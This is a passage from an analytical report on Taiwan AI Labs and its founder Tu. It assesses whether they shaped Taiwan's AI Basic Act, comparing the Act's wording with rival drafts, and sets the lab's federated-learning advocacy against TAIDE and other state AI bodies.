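In 2020, the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accused people in Taiwan of racist attacks on him, and Taiwan's government rejected the charge. Tu searched for related comments by Taiwanese users and reported no clear evidence of racism or personal abuse, though such a search can easily miss deleted posts and comments on other sites. The lab's analysis supported the government's side in a diplomatic dispute while the lab was developing tools for the government's epidemic response.

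The best reply is that working with ministries in an emergency is different from working for a party. Before the 2024 presidential election, the lab and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, released a song that used AI to imitate four presidential candidates from across the parties, to warn about faked recordings. A partisan group would probably have chosen its targets differently.

The lab's history can't settle the matter, because every national government it has worked with has been a DPP government. The party has held the presidency since 2016, the year before Tu started the lab. The lab's dealings with cities and counties run by other parties would be a fairer test, but it doesn't publish a full list of them.

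## What part has it played in the AI Basic Act and trustworthy AI policy?

Tu's advisory posts and the lab's work with ministries gave Tu and the lab chances to influence the AI Basic Act. But many other people were drafting AI laws, some years before the cabinet had a bill. The copyright scholar 章忠信 (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, traces the history back to May 2019, when the legislator Jason Hsu and 20 colleagues proposed a basic act on AI development. The Taiwan People's Party, a small opposition party, followed with a bill in September 2022.

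A year later, a law journal published 張麗卿 and colleagues' *人工智慧基本法草案總說明及草案條文* (2023), a complete draft AI basic act from outside the government, with 24 articles and a commentary on each. The draft came from the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation ("the law foundation"), which has no known connection with the lab.

The NSTC began work on the Act in 2024, put its draft out for public comment that July and sent it to the cabinet in October. In February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to MODA, whose responsibilities include risk management and data governance. On 28 August the cabinet approved a version that, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025), only slightly revised the NSTC's draft. The legislature, which also had several bills from its own members, passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026.

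Most of the government's text therefore existed by mid-2024. Anyone who wanted to change its basic principles had to persuade the NSTC by then or legislators later.

### Who runs it

The Act sets duties for the government, not for companies or individuals. It lists seven principles, including privacy, transparency and accountability, and requires ministries to write the detailed rules, so businesses have almost nothing in the Act itself to comply with yet.

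Responsibility is split because the cabinet and the legislature disagreed. The cabinet's bill named no central authority, but legislators insisted on naming the NSTC. They also won a national AI strategy committee under the premier, over the cabinet's objection that existing meetings between ministries could handle an emergency. MODA kept the technical work and must promote a risk classification framework that fits international standards. Each ministry then writes rules for its own field. The health ministry, for example, might use MODA's categories to decide what checks a diagnostic model needs.

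The committee first met on 23 June 2026. It agreed that Taiwan's "sovereign AI" should rest on local data and democratic values, and chose education, medicine, finance and justice for demonstration projects, according to *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026), a report by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency. *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (陳, 2026) reports that two members, the mayors of Taipei and Taichung, were absent. The committee must also draw up national guidelines for AI development, but no final version is known.

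MODA's framework is also unfinished. The ministry's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, lists it as future work, along with tools for evaluating AI and arrangements for sharing data. 謝 (2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* that in September 2026 an NSTC deputy minister said the government would take two years to set up risk management and data governance. This fits the timetable in the Act, which gives ministries until January 2028 to bring their rules into line with it.

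### Evidence of an advisory role

No document shows that Tu, the lab, its foundation or the Federated Learning Alliance helped write the Act. The table lists what is known, from the strongest kind of involvement to the weakest.

| Kind of involvement | Evidence for the lab or Tu |
|---|---|
| Seat on a body that drafted or runs the Act | None known |
| Testimony at a hearing | None known |
| Written comment on a draft | None known |
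| Public advocacy | Articles, interviews, a podcast and the alliance's announcements |

The gaps in the first three rows are partly due to incomplete records. The Act reserves places on the strategy committee for scholars, AI civil groups and industry, so Tu would be eligible, but no full list of members was available. A seat would give him influence over how the government applies the Act, but it would not show that he had shaped the text, because the Act created the committee.

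The legislature's hearings are just as hard to check. Ko Ju-chun, a legislator with his own AI bill, said he had convened the first hearing on the Act on 16 April 2025. In the Legislative Yuan's *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025), a transcript from the following month, he said several of the experts had raised open data, but he didn't name them. No attendance list was available.

MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* is no more specific about the government's consultation. It says the NSTC consulted industry, government and academia and held expert meetings, but names no participants. Tu could have attended one of these meetings.

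The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates official failings, did name its experts in a separate inquiry into Taiwan's work on language models, for which it held consultations in April 2024. On the shortage of training data, its investigation report, *調查報告*, quotes researchers from Academia Sinica, the national research academy, and people from two AI non-profits, one of them the Taiwan AI Academy. It doesn't quote Tu. The inquiry wasn't about the Act, but it shows that officials could get AI expertise from other non-profits.

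Huang ChaoHwei, Taiwan AI Labs' chief content officer since 2022, sits on the education ministry's media literacy committee, according to the PTS speaker page. That may give the lab a say in how schools teach pupils to judge news, but it has little to do with the AI Basic Act.

The advocacy is easy to document. Tu discussed data, regulation and export controls on China in *How AI Is Shaping Taiwan’s Security, Society, and Strategy*, a podcast from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. The programme notes mention his work on "advisory bodies shaping Taiwan’s digital future" without naming any. The alliance's 2021 announcement on AI Taiwan says that the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, had invited the lab to its annual conference to discuss responsible AI and data governance. The invitation is some evidence of the lab's standing abroad, though the lab wrote the announcement.

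Taiwan AI Labs lists the Act's milestones in its own history but doesn't claim any part in them. This suggests it had no role, because a lab that calls its pneumonia detector a world first would probably have mentioned contributing to the country's main AI law.

### Where the wording came from

The alliance argues that federated learning lets AI advance without institutions giving up their data. Parts of the Act sound similar. Article 4 directs the government to protect privacy, minimize the use of personal data, and encourage the reuse of data that isn't sensitive. Article 13 calls for ways to open, share and reuse data. Article 14 calls on ministries to promote privacy protection "by default" and "by design", which means building it into a system from the start.

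Federated learning is one way for a hospital to follow these articles. The hospital could also strip names from its records, train models on artificial records, or let researchers work only inside a secure system. The Act doesn't mention federated learning or favour it over the alternatives.

The ideas also have foreign sources. Data minimisation and data protection by design and by default are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. The NSTC's notes to its 2024 draft, which the Control Yuan reproduces, cite the EU's AI Act and an American executive order as models for the article on data. *人工智慧倫理規範的立法*, by the legal scholar 王紀軒, compares the ethical principles in the NSTC's draft with those in the law foundation's and finds that both differ little from the principles of other major countries.

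Ko's proposal on data was rather different from the lab's. He told the committee that the state should build a database for training AI, because research institutes, non-profits and start-ups couldn't afford to buy enough material. Encryption would keep shared data confidential. The lab's approach, federated learning, avoids that kind of central collection.

Audrey Tang's description of the Act would suit the lab better. Before the final vote, Tang said the negotiations had stressed data reuse and interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. She attributed this to the Taiwanese public's liking for personal computing and didn't credit any organisation. Tang later said the Act had a "key clause" on both. Article 13 covers reuse but doesn't mention interoperability.

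The law foundation's draft has left much clearer traces. Its Article 6 directs the government to budget generously for AI within its means, and Article 9 of the Act uses almost the same wording. The two texts' provisions on job placement help for people who lose work because of AI are also nearly identical. Both direct the government to review its existing rules, within three years in the draft and two in the Act. When Ko presented his bill, he listed the law foundation's five basic principles in the same order: autonomy, confidentiality, safety, inclusion and transparency.

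The matches are close and specific, and the law foundation published its text in 2023, before the government's draft. They don't prove that the foundation invented the wording. According to its commentary, the foundation modelled the budget article on Taiwan's laws on Chinese medicine and the cultural industries, and legislators may have drawn on the same laws. No comparable evidence links the Act to the lab.

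Tu could still have influenced the Act without contributing any of its wording, for example by persuading an official to keep a privacy clause, and the records don't rule this out. But so many people favoured such clauses that the Act would probably have contained them without him.

### What Tu argues for

Tu's position has changed little since 2021. He wants institutions to keep their own records and run AI on machines they control, and he says privacy and the ability to check a model's work make AI trustworthy.

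Tu's idea of sovereign AI overlaps with the government's but differs in emphasis. In September 2026 the cabinet's spokesperson described sovereign AI as a national capability that gives Taiwan strategic autonomy. In Tu's version, much of the control lies with each hospital or company that holds the data. A country could have the national capability without this local control if, for instance, a state agency ran one national model and everyone sent it their documents.

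Local control also has limits. A bank that runs a model on its own server keeps its documents private, but the model may still have been trained mostly on foreign text. A Taiwan AI Academy official told the Control Yuan that adapting a foreign model was like teaching a foreign student, who will always keep an accent. That objection would also apply to FedGPT if its developers started from a foreign model.

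The more important omission is people's rights. While the bill was still before the legislature, the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal reform group, argued in *Is Anyone There?* that the draft was labelled human-centred but offered only seven vague principles. The group wanted enforceable rights, including the right to an explanation of an automated decision, to opt out and to a remedy. It also wanted the law to ban some uses of AI.

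The final Act addresses only part of this criticism. It directs the government to avoid harmful uses of AI and to arrange liability and compensation for high-risk AI, but it doesn't give people the right to demand an explanation when an algorithm refuses them a loan. 章忠信, writing from the field of copyright, similarly argues that the Act's biggest flaw is its failure to spell out people's basic rights, more than its lack of penalties.

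Tu's version of trustworthy AI wouldn't fill that gap. Federated learning lets a hospital keep control of its records, but patients may have no say in whether the hospital joins a project or what the finished model is for. The Judicial Reform Foundation took part in a constitutional case over the national health insurance database, according to its campaign page. Tu had named that insurance programme's data as one of Taiwan's advantages in medical AI. The foundation is now consulting the public on a Digital Bill of Rights. Tu has published no known proposal on patients' rights over such data.

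### Bodies with an official mandate

The lab is one of several organisations working on trustworthy or sovereign AI, some of which belong to the state. The closest comparison is TAIDE (the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine), a language model for Traditional Chinese that the NSTC started in April 2023. It focuses on five everyday tasks: translating Chinese into English, translating English into Chinese, writing articles, writing letters and summarising. The NSTC told the Control Yuan that a small version of TAIDE did nearly as well on these tasks as a Meta model almost nine times its size.

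TAIDE's official mandate didn't get it much data. The Control Yuan found that the project had only 58 training datasets from the public sector, and only two of them were available in full on the government's open data platform. MODA said it had offered the team about 1,692 datasets, but the team used none of them, and MODA didn't know what had happened to them. The team instead asked agencies one by one for permission to use their data. The publicly funded Central News Agency wanted payment for its articles, while the private news site ETtoday was willing to provide its articles for free.

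Copyright caused much of the delay. Only four of 186 government websites had a copyright waiver clear enough for developers to copy their text without asking permission. Federated learning, the lab's main policy idea, would have done little to solve this problem, which the Control Yuan identified. It is designed for data that is too private to share, such as hospital records, whereas most of the text TAIDE lacked was already public but had not been cleared for training.

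TAIDE was also short of staff. Its full-time engineers fell from six in the first phase to two in the second, and its part-time researchers from 32 to 22. The Control Yuan warned that TAIDE could become marginal if few people used it. But when MODA gave 60 software companies and start-ups access to computing power in 2024, 22 of them chose to adapt TAIDE. There is no known independent test comparing TAIDE with the lab's FedGPT.

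The health ministry has extended its use of federated learning, the lab's preferred method. In January 2026 it announced an International High-Computing and Federated Learning Center, which will train medical models for use across hospitals and develop ways to certify them. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the ministry had been expanding the centre since 2024 and that the centre should also support work with Thailand.

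This is the best sign that an idea the lab promotes has become state policy. The lab was organising hospitals around federated learning by 2021, three years before the ministry began the expansion, and it had worked with the health authorities during the pandemic. Its example may well have helped, but hospitals in other countries were using the method too, and no document links the lab to the centre. The ministry could become a customer for the lab's technology or a competitor with far better access to hospitals.

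MODA has the official role in trustworthy AI more broadly. 章忠信 writes that it set up a centre for testing AI products and systems, using methods that draw on international standards, American risk guidance and the EU's work on trustworthy AI. The Act requires officials to consult industry, scholars and civil groups on how such tests should work, which gives both the lab and its competitors an opening to influence the rules from now on.

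Other bodies compete to represent Taiwan on AI. At London Tech Week in June 2026, the head of the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence spoke about Taiwan's ambition to be strong in software as well as hardware, according to CNA's *台灣發展AI拚轉型「軟硬體俱佳」強權 專家提建議* (2026). The health ministry also has centres that validate medical AI, and National Taiwan University has an AI centre, but budget figures were not available for either.

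TAIONE, a foundation launched in July 2026, reportedly has NT$300 million for its first three years. That is NT$100 million a year, enough to employ about 67 people at the NT$1.5 million each assumed earlier for the lab's staff. Without the lab's accounts, it is impossible to say whether TAIONE or the lab has more money.
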